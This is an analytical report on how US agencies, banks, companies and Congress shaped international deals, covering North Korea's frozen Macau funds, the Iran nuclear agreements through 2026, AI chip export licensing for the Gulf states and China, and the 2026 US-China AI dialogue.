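The United States, North Korea, South Korea, China, Japan and Russia tried again in the six-party talks. In a joint statement on 19 September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes. The others offered energy aid and agreed to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time".

Four days earlier, the US Treasury had accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of helping North Korean companies launder money. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, published its formal notice, *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution* (2005), on 20 September. The notice designated the bank a "primary money laundering concern" under section 311 of the Patriot Act.

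This finding did not itself freeze any money, but the Treasury also proposed to ban American banks from holding accounts for Banco Delta Asia, and the bank's depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Macau's authorities then took control of the bank and froze 50 North Korean accounts worth $24 million, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal*. Banks elsewhere also began refusing North Korean business because they would not risk losing access to dollars for such a small customer.

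North Korea attended a three-day meeting in November 2005 and then boycotted the talks for more than a year, during which it tested its first nuclear bomb. The State Department's spokesman insisted that the Treasury's action was "completely separate from the six-party talks", according to *US Officials Brief North Koreans on Financial Penalties* (2006). The two were legally separate, but North Korea would not negotiate until Washington dealt with the frozen money.

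Whether this was a bureaucratic veto depends on whether the Treasury acted against the president's policy. *Banco Delta Asia, North Korea’s Frozen Funds*, a critical account, argues that the Treasury wanted to block North Korea's access to money whatever the consequences for the talks. Yet the Bush administration had begun its campaign against North Korean smuggling and counterfeiting in 2003. According to the Treasury's announcement of the action, the law also requires it to consult the State and Justice departments before making such a finding, so the State Department had a chance to object. The timing could reflect a careless clash between departments, or a deliberate policy of pressuring North Korea while negotiating with it.

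The talks might have stalled even without the Treasury's action against the bank. The day after the joint statement, North Korea said it would not give up its weapons until it received a reactor, while the Americans wanted disarmament first. The Arms Control Association reported that the two sides still disagreed about this order after the Treasury acted. But North Korea's behaviour in 2007 suggests that the money mattered a great deal.

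In February 2007 North Korea promised to shut down Yongbyon within 60 days. The written agreement did not mention the bank, but both governments are thought to have understood that Washington would resolve the matter within those 60 days, according to the National Committee on North Korea, an American organisation. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. backs release of N. Korea funds* reported that the Treasury closed its investigation in March, which allowed Macau to return the money. A few days later, the U.S. Treasury's *Statement by DAS Glaser on the Disposition of DPRK-Related Funds* announced a plan to send about $25 million to a North Korean account at the Bank of China in Beijing.

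The Bank of China refused to take the North Korean money held at Banco Delta Asia in Macau. The Treasury had just confirmed its accusation against Banco Delta Asia and banned American banks from dealing with it, so other banks thought it was dangerous to handle the money. The Heritage Foundation's *Banking Transfer Plays to North Korean Demands* points to another obstacle, a US law that makes it a crime to handle the proceeds of crime. In June the money went from Macau through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to Russia's central bank, and then to a North Korean account at a commercial bank in Russia's Far East. North Korea shut the reactor in July, three months late.

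By then the White House, the State Department and the Treasury all wanted to return the money. A few Treasury officials had needed only days to make other banks avoid this one, but the government took months to find a bank willing to accept its customers' deposits.

North Korea disabled much of the Yongbyon complex and blew up its cooling tower in June 2008. The talks broke down that December over how to verify North Korea's declaration of its nuclear activities, and the country expelled inspectors again the following April.

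### Iran's fuel swap

In 2009 Iran needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. It also had a growing stock of low-enriched uranium, which it could enrich further to make a bomb. At a meeting in Geneva on 1 October, Iranian negotiators accepted in principle a plan to send most of this uranium abroad, probably to Russia, and get it back as reactor fuel. Diplomats settled the details in Vienna later that month, "pending final review in respective capitals", as the Belfer Center at Harvard describes it.

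President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad seemed to welcome the plan, but politicians who agreed on little else attacked it. Ali Larijani, the speaker of parliament and a former nuclear negotiator, suspected the United States of secretly planning to take Iran's uranium, according to the Arms Control Association. Mir Hossein Mousavi, who had lost that year's disputed presidential election to Ahmadinejad, warned that the government was backing itself into a corner, the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported.

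The Nation's *Iran Split on Nukes* explains why the opposition attacked a deal much like one it had wanted. Before the election, reformists told the magazine's reporter that Mousavi would seek such an agreement if he won, and that Ahmadinejad's side would then denounce it. Analysts expected that if Ahmadinejad won, he would seek the deal and the reformists would denounce it. Changing a deal's terms wins few votes when opponents object to their rival getting the credit.

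Iran did not approve the draft. It asked to hand over its uranium in Iran, and only when the fuel arrived. It also denied breaking a promise. According to a summary by MEMRI, an institute that translates Middle Eastern media, Iran said its negotiators had never agreed to the proposal in Vienna.

The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had the final say and could have approved the swap despite everyone's objections. The critics blocked it only if they changed his mind or gave him an excuse to refuse, and outsiders don't know what he thought. The case looks like involuntary defection by Ahmadinejad, but it may equally have been a refusal by Khamenei.

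The argument in Tehran also used up time. The Americans wanted to remove about 1,200 kilograms because that would leave Iran with much less than the roughly one tonne it would need to make a bomb. Iran kept enriching during the dispute, so the same shipment became less valuable:

| Date | Iran's approximate stock | Left after sending away 1,200 kg |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | 1,600 kg | 400 kg |
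| November 2009 | 1,800 kg | 600 kg |
| May 2010 | 2,400 kg | 1,200 kg |

The November figure comes from *Iran Rejects the Uranium Deal* (Kam, 2009). In May 2010 Iran accepted a version of the swap that Brazil and Turkey had negotiated, again for 1,200 kilograms. By then Iran had begun enriching some uranium to 20%, and the United States rejected the offer. The UN Security Council imposed new sanctions the next month.

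### The 2015 deal and the American exit

Iran reached a much broader agreement in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below the 90% typical of weapons, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Iran also removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and accepted closer inspection. In return, the others lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb, up from two or three months.

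President Obama had little prospect of winning 67 Senate votes for a treaty. In a letter reproduced by the legal website Lawfare, the State Department wrote that the JCPOA was "not a treaty or an executive agreement, and is not a signed document", but Iran's foreign minister maintained that it was binding.

Under a law passed that spring, Congress could vote to block the deal but did not have to approve it. In September, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 needed. Obama could therefore carry out the JCPOA with the support of only 42 senators, but the deal lacked a majority in either chamber.

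Testimony to Congress published by FDD (2018), a Washington think tank that opposed the Iran deal, quotes a prediction made during Obama's presidency that the next president could lawfully scrap the deal and restore sanctions. President Trump did so on 8 May 2018.

International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, apart from twice holding slightly too much heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Trump objected mostly to the terms. Several limits would expire after 10 or 15 years, and the JCPOA did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. He also cited Iranian documents that Israeli agents had stolen that year, which showed that Iran had lied about its pre-2003 weapons research. The documents were a good reason to distrust Iran but did not show that it was breaking the limits in 2018.

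Making the JCPOA a treaty might not have prevented the American exit, since Carter and Bush had each withdrawn from a treaty without Congress's approval. Needing 67 Senate votes might have forced Obama to seek terms that more Republicans could accept, but Iran would probably have rejected them, so the more likely alternative to the JCPOA was no deal.

Britain, France and Germany stayed in the JCPOA and told their companies that they could keep trading with Iran. But American sanctions also punished foreign firms that traded there, and most large companies chose to keep their access to the American market. The three governments set up a payments channel for trade with Iran. It completed its first transaction, for medical goods, in March 2020 and closed three years later, having done almost no business. Like Japan's trade ministry in 1986, the three governments had made a promise that depended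 on private companies.

Iran kept to the limits for a year after Trump left the deal. In May 2019 it began to gradually abandon them, and it later enriched uranium to 60%, according to a timeline in The Washington Times (2026). Iran's parliament made a reversal harder in December 2020, after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist. Over President Rouhani's objections, it passed a law that required enrichment to 20% and threatened to restrict inspections. Joe Biden was then preparing to take office and return to the deal. In the talks that followed, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which Biden could not give.

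While both sides carried out the deal, from January 2016 to May 2018, it kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Iran kept to the uranium limits for another year after the United States withdrew. This order of events makes American withdrawal the best explanation for why Iran stopped complying, but Iranian bad faith better explains how far Iran then went. Enriching uranium to 5% or 20% would already have put pressure on the Europeans, and Iran had no convincing civilian use for uranium enriched to 60%.

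### The return of UN sanctions

The Security Council had endorsed the JCPOA in 2015 with an unusual safeguard. If any participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Negotiators designed this to stop Russia or China from protecting Iran.

Trump tried to use the procedure in August 2020. Most of the Council's members replied that the United States had stopped being a participant when it left the deal, so by leaving it had lost the strongest remedy the JCPOA offered.

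Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so was due to expire. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June, and Iran had since suspended cooperation with international inspectors. The Europeans offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let the inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran's response did not satisfy them, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

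As its designers intended, no veto could stop the safeguard from restoring the sanctions automatically. But governments still had to enforce them, and Russia and China refused to recognise the result. China was by far the largest buyer of Iranian oil.

### War and the memorandum of June 2026

Oman mediated three rounds of talks between American and Iranian negotiators in early 2026. After the third, on 26 February, Oman's foreign minister said a deal was within reach. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei.

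Accounts of the talks differed. *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that American officials said Iran had shown "no seriousness" and had refused both an offer of free nuclear fuel and any discussion of its missiles. An official familiar with the negotiations said that Iran had offered to pause enrichment, accept monitoring and stop building up its uranium stock. Iran probably still had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, though earlier bombing had left it hard to reach. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said he saw no organised programme to make weapons. The positions were far enough apart that the talks might have failed even if the attack had not interrupted them.

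Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April and then a memorandum of understanding, which Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) lists the main terms. Both countries would stop fighting "on all fronts, including in Lebanon", and the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, would reopen. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium under inspection, and the United States would lift all sanctions on Iran. The two countries gave themselves 60 days to negotiate the details.

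The memorandum had better domestic backing in Iran than the 2009 swap, at least formally. The new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, said publicly that he had permitted the signature despite holding a "different view" of the terms. The US Treasury also helped this time by quickly issuing a licence for Iran to sell oil until 21 August. But Trump could not deliver all the sanctions relief alone. Some American sanctions are set by statutes that only Congress can repeal, and only the Security Council could lift the UN sanctions.

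The first break came from Israel, whose prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that the memorandum did not bind his country and kept troops in southern Lebanon. About two weeks after the announcement, the United States accused Iran of attacking two ships with drones in the Strait of Hormuz and struck back. Negotiators still met in Doha at the end of June, but the memorandum soon broke down over control of the strait. By late August, Trump had lost interest in reviving it on the original terms, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

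The talks remained deadlocked on 1 December. After eight years of broken arrangements, neither Iran nor the United States was willing to act first. Iran wanted the United States to lift its naval blockade before normal shipping resumed, and would discuss its nuclear programme only after Washington had met its conditions. The United States wanted assurances for shipping and insisted on including the nuclear programme in any initial negotiations, according to Arab News' *Iran says Pakistan, Qatar still relaying proposals to US*.

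## AI chip deals with the Gulf states and China

US promises to Iran and North Korea depended on banks, fuel suppliers and foreign companies. A promise to let another country buy American AI chips also depends on a regulator, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which must issue an export licence or change its rules so that the buyer doesn't need one. A private company, usually Nvidia, must then choose to ship the chips, and the buyer's government must let them in.

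Since 2025 the Trump administration has promised chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and has allowed some sales to China. The Gulf sales follow agreements between governments, while the sales to China depend on a US licensing policy that did not oblige China to buy anything. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would permit sales to China of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its licensing policy to match. The two sets of sales are still useful to compare because both depended on BIS and much the same chip makers, and both had critics in Congress.

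| Date | Buyer | Promised or requested | Licensed | Shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | UAE | Cooperation on AI and chips | – | – |
| Later in 2025 | UAE | – | Up to 35,000 | A first batch by mid-July 2026 |
| Later in 2025 | Saudi Arabia | – | Up to 35,000 | Unclear |
| December 2025 to 11 May 2026 | China | 3.4 million | 879,868 | None reported by May |
| 10 July 2026 | UAE | – | Approved buyers no longer need a licence | Unclear |
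| 14 July 2026 | China | – | More buyers cleared | "Very few" |
| November 2026 | China | – | – | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s |
| 23 November 2026 | Qatar | 300,000 | US approval announced | Unclear |

### The UAE's wait for licences

The United States and the UAE agreed in May 2025 to cooperate on AI and semiconductors, but the agreement did not remove the need for export licences. That month the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to license advanced chips worldwide. It still required licences for certain groups of countries. The UAE was in one of them, Group D:4, which is for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the rule that eventually changed this.

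American officials had long feared that chips sold to the Gulf would end up in China. WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) gives this as the reason the United States had prohibited major sales to the Gulf. G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that was to buy many of the chips, had divested from the Chinese firm Huawei. But other Emirati funds still invest in China, as the political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business publication.

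An Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, in a $500 million deal, and Democrats in Congress also asked whether this had influenced the chip approvals. The purchase does not prove that it did, but it gives opponents a reason to reopen the approvals even if no chips have been diverted.

In 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, the Emirati firm G42 and Humain, a Saudi firm backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The UAE did not get lasting access until a rule was issued in July 2026, 14 months after the framework. Many investment treaties take longer than that to enter into force, but chips go out of date faster than treaty terms do.

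Some chips arrived before the rule. Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, announced a first batch in an earlier Gulf News report, which Varghese linked to in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*.

### How the Iran war helped the UAE

The war that began in February 2026 made the Gulf a riskier place for data centres. In March, strikes hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE, damaging two of the company's data-centre zones there. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its UAE zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because the site had helped American military intelligence.

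Park thinks it is reasonable to ask whether a site's exposure to attack should affect its access to chips. After an attack, a global cloud company can move its customers' work to another country, but a government that runs its own data centre has fewer places to move its work. Builders still seem interested in the Middle East, which has roughly one gigawatt of data-centre capacity, another 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 more in planning, according to figures that EnterpriseAM cites.

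Yet the same war strengthened the UAE's position with Washington. BIS wrote in the July rule that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American campaign against Iran. The rule moved the UAE into Group A:5, which includes close US allies, and removed it from two lists of countries that raise weapons concerns.

Emirati help in the war probably made generous terms easier to defend in Washington, but the war was probably not the main reason for the rule, since the framework came nine months before the fighting. BIS also cited trade, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's own export controls, though a government's published reasons are only a rough guide to its motives. The case shows that a change in outside conditions can rescue or improve an agreement as well as end it.

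The rule did not open the UAE to unlimited sales. BIS kept a licence requirement for AI chips that the country's new status would otherwise have removed, and then exempted particular buyers:

- UAE government agencies can receive advanced chips without a licence, but state-owned companies and government contractors cannot use this exemption.
- G42 and its cloud-computing business, Core42, have the same access until 6 April 2027.
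- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries have it with no end date. They are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, got no exemption, but BIS said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving it.

Any other company can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

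### G42's deadline

G42 and Core42 could lose their exemption nine months after receiving it. BIS said that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply for approval to keep it.

Nobody outside the government seems to know what this means. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language. G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake to an American owner. Bloomberg reported in September that the company had held exploratory talks about such a sale. G42 says only that it already has American shareholders and partners and will comply with the requirements.

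The wording of the rule adds to the uncertainty. The phrase about becoming US companies appears only in the explanation BIS published with the rule. Under the binding text, the exemption expires automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. So even if G42 moved its headquarters to the United States in March, it would still need notice from BIS to keep the exemption.

The analysts offered three explanations for the deadline. Washington may want a date on which to check for leaks to China. It may want a concession it can trade for something else, such as progress on the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Or it may want an American stake in G42, like the one it has taken in Intel. All three would give Washington new leverage after the UAE had already helped in the war.

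Becoming an American company would also make it hard for G42 to keep selling "sovereign AI", meaning computing that foreign governments can use without placing their data under American law. American warrants can reach data that US companies hold anywhere in the world. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep G42's current status rather than restructure the company.

The UAE has leverage too. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake own shares in G42, and Emirati money supports OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The United States also wants to keep its military bases in the country. The UAE therefore looks less likely to lose access outright in April than to have it renewed with new conditions.

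### Saudi Arabia's licence and Qatar's 300,000 chips

Saudi Arabia began with the same number of chips as the UAE but now has weaker access. It holds a licence, which BIS can revoke for a particular product or user, while the UAE has a status written into the regulations. Park suggests that the UAE benefited from closer defence ties and from having a BIS officer stationed there to watch for smuggling. She is less sure that China explains the difference, because members of Congress have criticised both countries for their Chinese connections.

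The UAE's advantage is also less secure than it looks. Export-control law let BIS issue the July rule without notice or public comment, and BIS could reverse it the same way.

On 23 November 2026 the administration announced a much larger sale, to Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values it at tens of billions of dollars. (SI, or "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.) According to the WSJ, the deal covers 300,000 chips, more than eight times the number first approved for the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres in Qatar, and the rest to QAI, a Qatari state company.

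That division may make the deal more durable. The United States can punish an American owner that lets a banned customer use its chips much more easily than it can punish a foreign state company, so it can enforce the deal's terms without relying entirely on Qatari officials. The drawback is that Qatar controls only about a third of the chips.

A week later Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. Both announcements came during an uproar in Washington over chip sales to China, so the uproar was evidently not about chip exports in general.

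### Allowing the H200 into China

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that China could buy Nvidia's H200 and a similar chip from AMD, the MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra recounts. Until then BIS had presumed that it would refuse applications to sell such chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced that presumption with a case-by-case review. It imposed several conditions:

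- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The sales could not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from chips meant for them.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers and keep banned users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment in the United States before export.

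The testing requirement brought the chips into the United States, where the government could also collect its share. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the US simultaneously raised tariffs on chips with the same performance.

The administration's case was partly commercial. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported that officials also argued the chips on sale were generations behind the latest technology. China hawks in Congress doubted that the chips' age made them harmless, since Chinese firms were eager to get them.

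### Approvals without deliveries

Companies soon asked to sell far more chips than the rule could easily allow. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that they applied to sell 3.4 million to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved more than 879,000, or about 26%. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number as 879,868.

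Some of the other 74% may still have been pending rather than refused. The volume cap alone would have prevented BIS from approving all the applications, because American customers would first have had to receive at least 6.8 million of the same chips.

The approved chips were slow to arrive. In May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but amounted to "very few". BIS was still approving buyers at the time, and Forkast lists a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and the server maker Maginfra among the latest.

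The committee published its figures on 19 November. The records label the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). By then Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, at least for a time, despite "receiving some licences", as it said in a statement quoted in Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Reuters doesn't say how much Nvidia earned from the few chips it delivered or how much the government collected.

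The choice of buyers caused more trouble than the number of chips. Tencent was approved for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. His criticism relies partly on hindsight, because the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared them.

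Other approvals are harder to defend. Reporters from The New York Times visited the Chinese offices of Maginfra and another listed company, New Matrix, and found them empty. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the committee, called the two "fake companies", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*. Commerce replied that it had followed national security rules and that every allocation came with a finding that the chips were unlikely to go elsewhere. A review should catch empty offices, even though they don't prove smuggling.

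### The rule on rented computing

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent time on one in another country. BIS once advised that export controls did not cover computing power provided as a service, because the provider sends the customer no chip or software. Wise, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, explains that BIS began closing related gaps in May 2026, when it confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips applied to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they were located.

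BIS went much further with a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or several other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. The January rule covered chips of less than 21,000 units each, so about 570 chips near that limit would reach the threshold. With more advanced chips, about 330 would be enough.

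Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't get one risk losing access to future exports. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Lawyers at WilmerHale took this unusually frank wording as a sign that government officials disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all.

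The BIS rule on remote access to advanced AI chips may have a legal weakness. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed a new law. The House passed that bill in January, but BIS issued the rule under its existing powers. A data-centre company challenging the rule could cite the agency's earlier position.

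China's foreign ministry said the US measures violated understandings between the two countries and promised a response, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The complaint is hard to assess without knowing which understandings the ministry meant, but it shows that a government can feel cheated when another country changes its licensing policy, even if that policy was never part of a signed agreement.

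### Pressure from Congress

Republicans led much of the resistance to Trump's chip policy. On 21 January 2026, a week after BIS eased the rules, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act. The bill would let Congress block chip exports to countries such as China, and would ban sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips to China for two years, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Roll Call (2026) reported that the White House opposed the bill.

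In March the committee also approved a bill against chip smuggling. In a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement (2026), Mast said that exports required "confidence that they don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". Meanwhile, Congress was preparing to raise BIS's budget to $235 million. The extra money could make reviews faster as well as stricter, so not everything Congress did threatened future sales.

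By July the Senate Armed Services Committee had added the Overwatch Act to its draft of the annual defence bill. That version would give Congress 30 days to pass a joint resolution against a particular export licence. A president could veto the resolution, so opponents would usually need two-thirds of each chamber to stop a sale. Congress had a similar power to block the 2015 Iran deal but could not get enough votes.

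Publicity has been a quicker tool than legislation. Existing export-control law gave Mast the authority to release the licensing records in November, and his committee also planned hearings in December with Kessler and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

### Why so few H200s reached China

BIS's review explains part of the delay. Nvidia's spokesman said the process took more than six months. Laboratory tests and the other conditions could also hold up chips after BIS had approved their sale. But slow licensing cannot fully explain the delay, because about ten companies had approval in May and Nvidia had still shipped very few chips by mid-July.

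The Chinese government is a more likely cause of that second delay. By the time BIS announced the new policy on 13 January, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a note in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). One American official's remark is weak evidence of a decision in Beijing, but it fits the rest of the record. Applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies wanted them, so something other than weak demand probably kept the approved buyers from taking delivery. However, exporters may have applied for more than they expected to sell, and the 25% charge may have deterred some buyers.

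If Beijing did hold its companies back, it had an easier task than Japan's trade ministry, which tried to get Japanese companies to buy foreign chips under the 1986 chip agreement. A government can stop a purchase at the border more easily than it can make a company buy. China also broke no promise by refusing, since it had never agreed to buy.

Nvidia's decision to stop shipping came later and is harder to interpret, because the company announced it without giving a reason. Nvidia may have lost hope of Chinese approval, or decided that small sales were not worth the American conditions and the criticism in Congress. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that earlier in November the company had told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, which suggests it was already trying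 to reduce its political exposure.

US rules on chip exports changed repeatedly in 2025. In January, the Biden administration issued a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, including the Gulf states. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply, and that same week announced AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Policy on China also shifted. In April, the administration required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip there, which halted sales. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

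The scandal may explain the timing, but it cannot explain why so few H200s had arrived by July, and it does not fully explain the rule. The House had voted for similar controls in January, BIS had tightened its guidance in May, and lawyers at Morrison Foerster had expected some of the changes. More likely, the scandal made it politically harder to keep leaving a known gap open.

### Whether agency review protects or undermines the deals

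Supporters of agency review can point out that a chip is hard to recover once it has left the country, so a mistaken approval could give a foreign military years of computing power, a greater harm than a lost sale. Presidents and foreign leaders lack the time and information to check thousands of buyers, and officials can attach conditions that let a sale go ahead more safely. Foreign governments also know that American law requires licences, so they have little reason to treat a president's announcement as the final decision.

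The Chinese records give reason to think review was needed, but also to doubt how well BIS carried it out. If Maginfra and New Matrix were fronts, BIS approved too much. It approved hundreds of thousands of chips under Trump's policy, and the strictest new rule came from the Treasury and his National Security Council. This weakens the common picture of officials quietly frustrating a leader's deal. Unless Trump objected to that rule, it was a change of policy rather than a bureaucratic veto.

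Critics can answer that buyers do not care which office changed the policy. In less than a year, BIS eased sales to China and then restricted a workaround that its own guidance had seemed to permit. Data centres that relied on the old guidance now have 90 days to obtain a licence. The UAE helped the United States in a war, then became subject to a rule that could cut off its leading AI company nine months later. Governments that plan power stations and data centres over a decade will put less trust in such promises, and some will pay more for chips from a supplier they consider steadier.

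Much of this uncertainty comes from vague rules and sudden reversals rather than from review itself. BIS could tell G42 what counts as a US company without giving up its right to refuse. The UAE rule already limits delay by giving the commerce secretary 30 days to decide on a new buyer, but that deadline doesn't protect a company if BIS later withdraws its approval.

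## AI safety accords and proposed limits on AI development

Chip deals give officials something definite to license or refuse, but the AI safety accords of 2026 require much less of them. The United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither accepted any limit on developing it. Researchers have designed such limits in some detail but say the political will to adopt them is missing.

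### Two names for one dialogue

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government published its own account of what the two leaders had agreed. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. The Chinese account is a list published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

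| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not on the list |

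China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it. Most AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, so a channel for "SI incidents", read literally, would cover nothing that exists today. But the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so the wording probably makes little practical difference. It matters more that neither government has defined an "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

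These are political statements, so no legislature had to approve them and either leader can drop them. Their contents were unlikely to provoke opposition at home. Negotiators kept chip export controls out of the AI talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Just before meeting Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (*Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

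The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry wants AI governed mainly through the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The talks can continue despite this disagreement as long as the two sides only exchange views.

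### The Shenzhen understanding

Chinese officials count a September meeting as the first session. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* quotes the commerce ministry as saying that the meeting took place during trade consultations in the United States. The two governments had already held official talks on AI in Switzerland in May 2024, so the 2026 dialogue was a fresh start after earlier contact.

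The United States and China were still setting up the incident channel in early November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November on a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other. He also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

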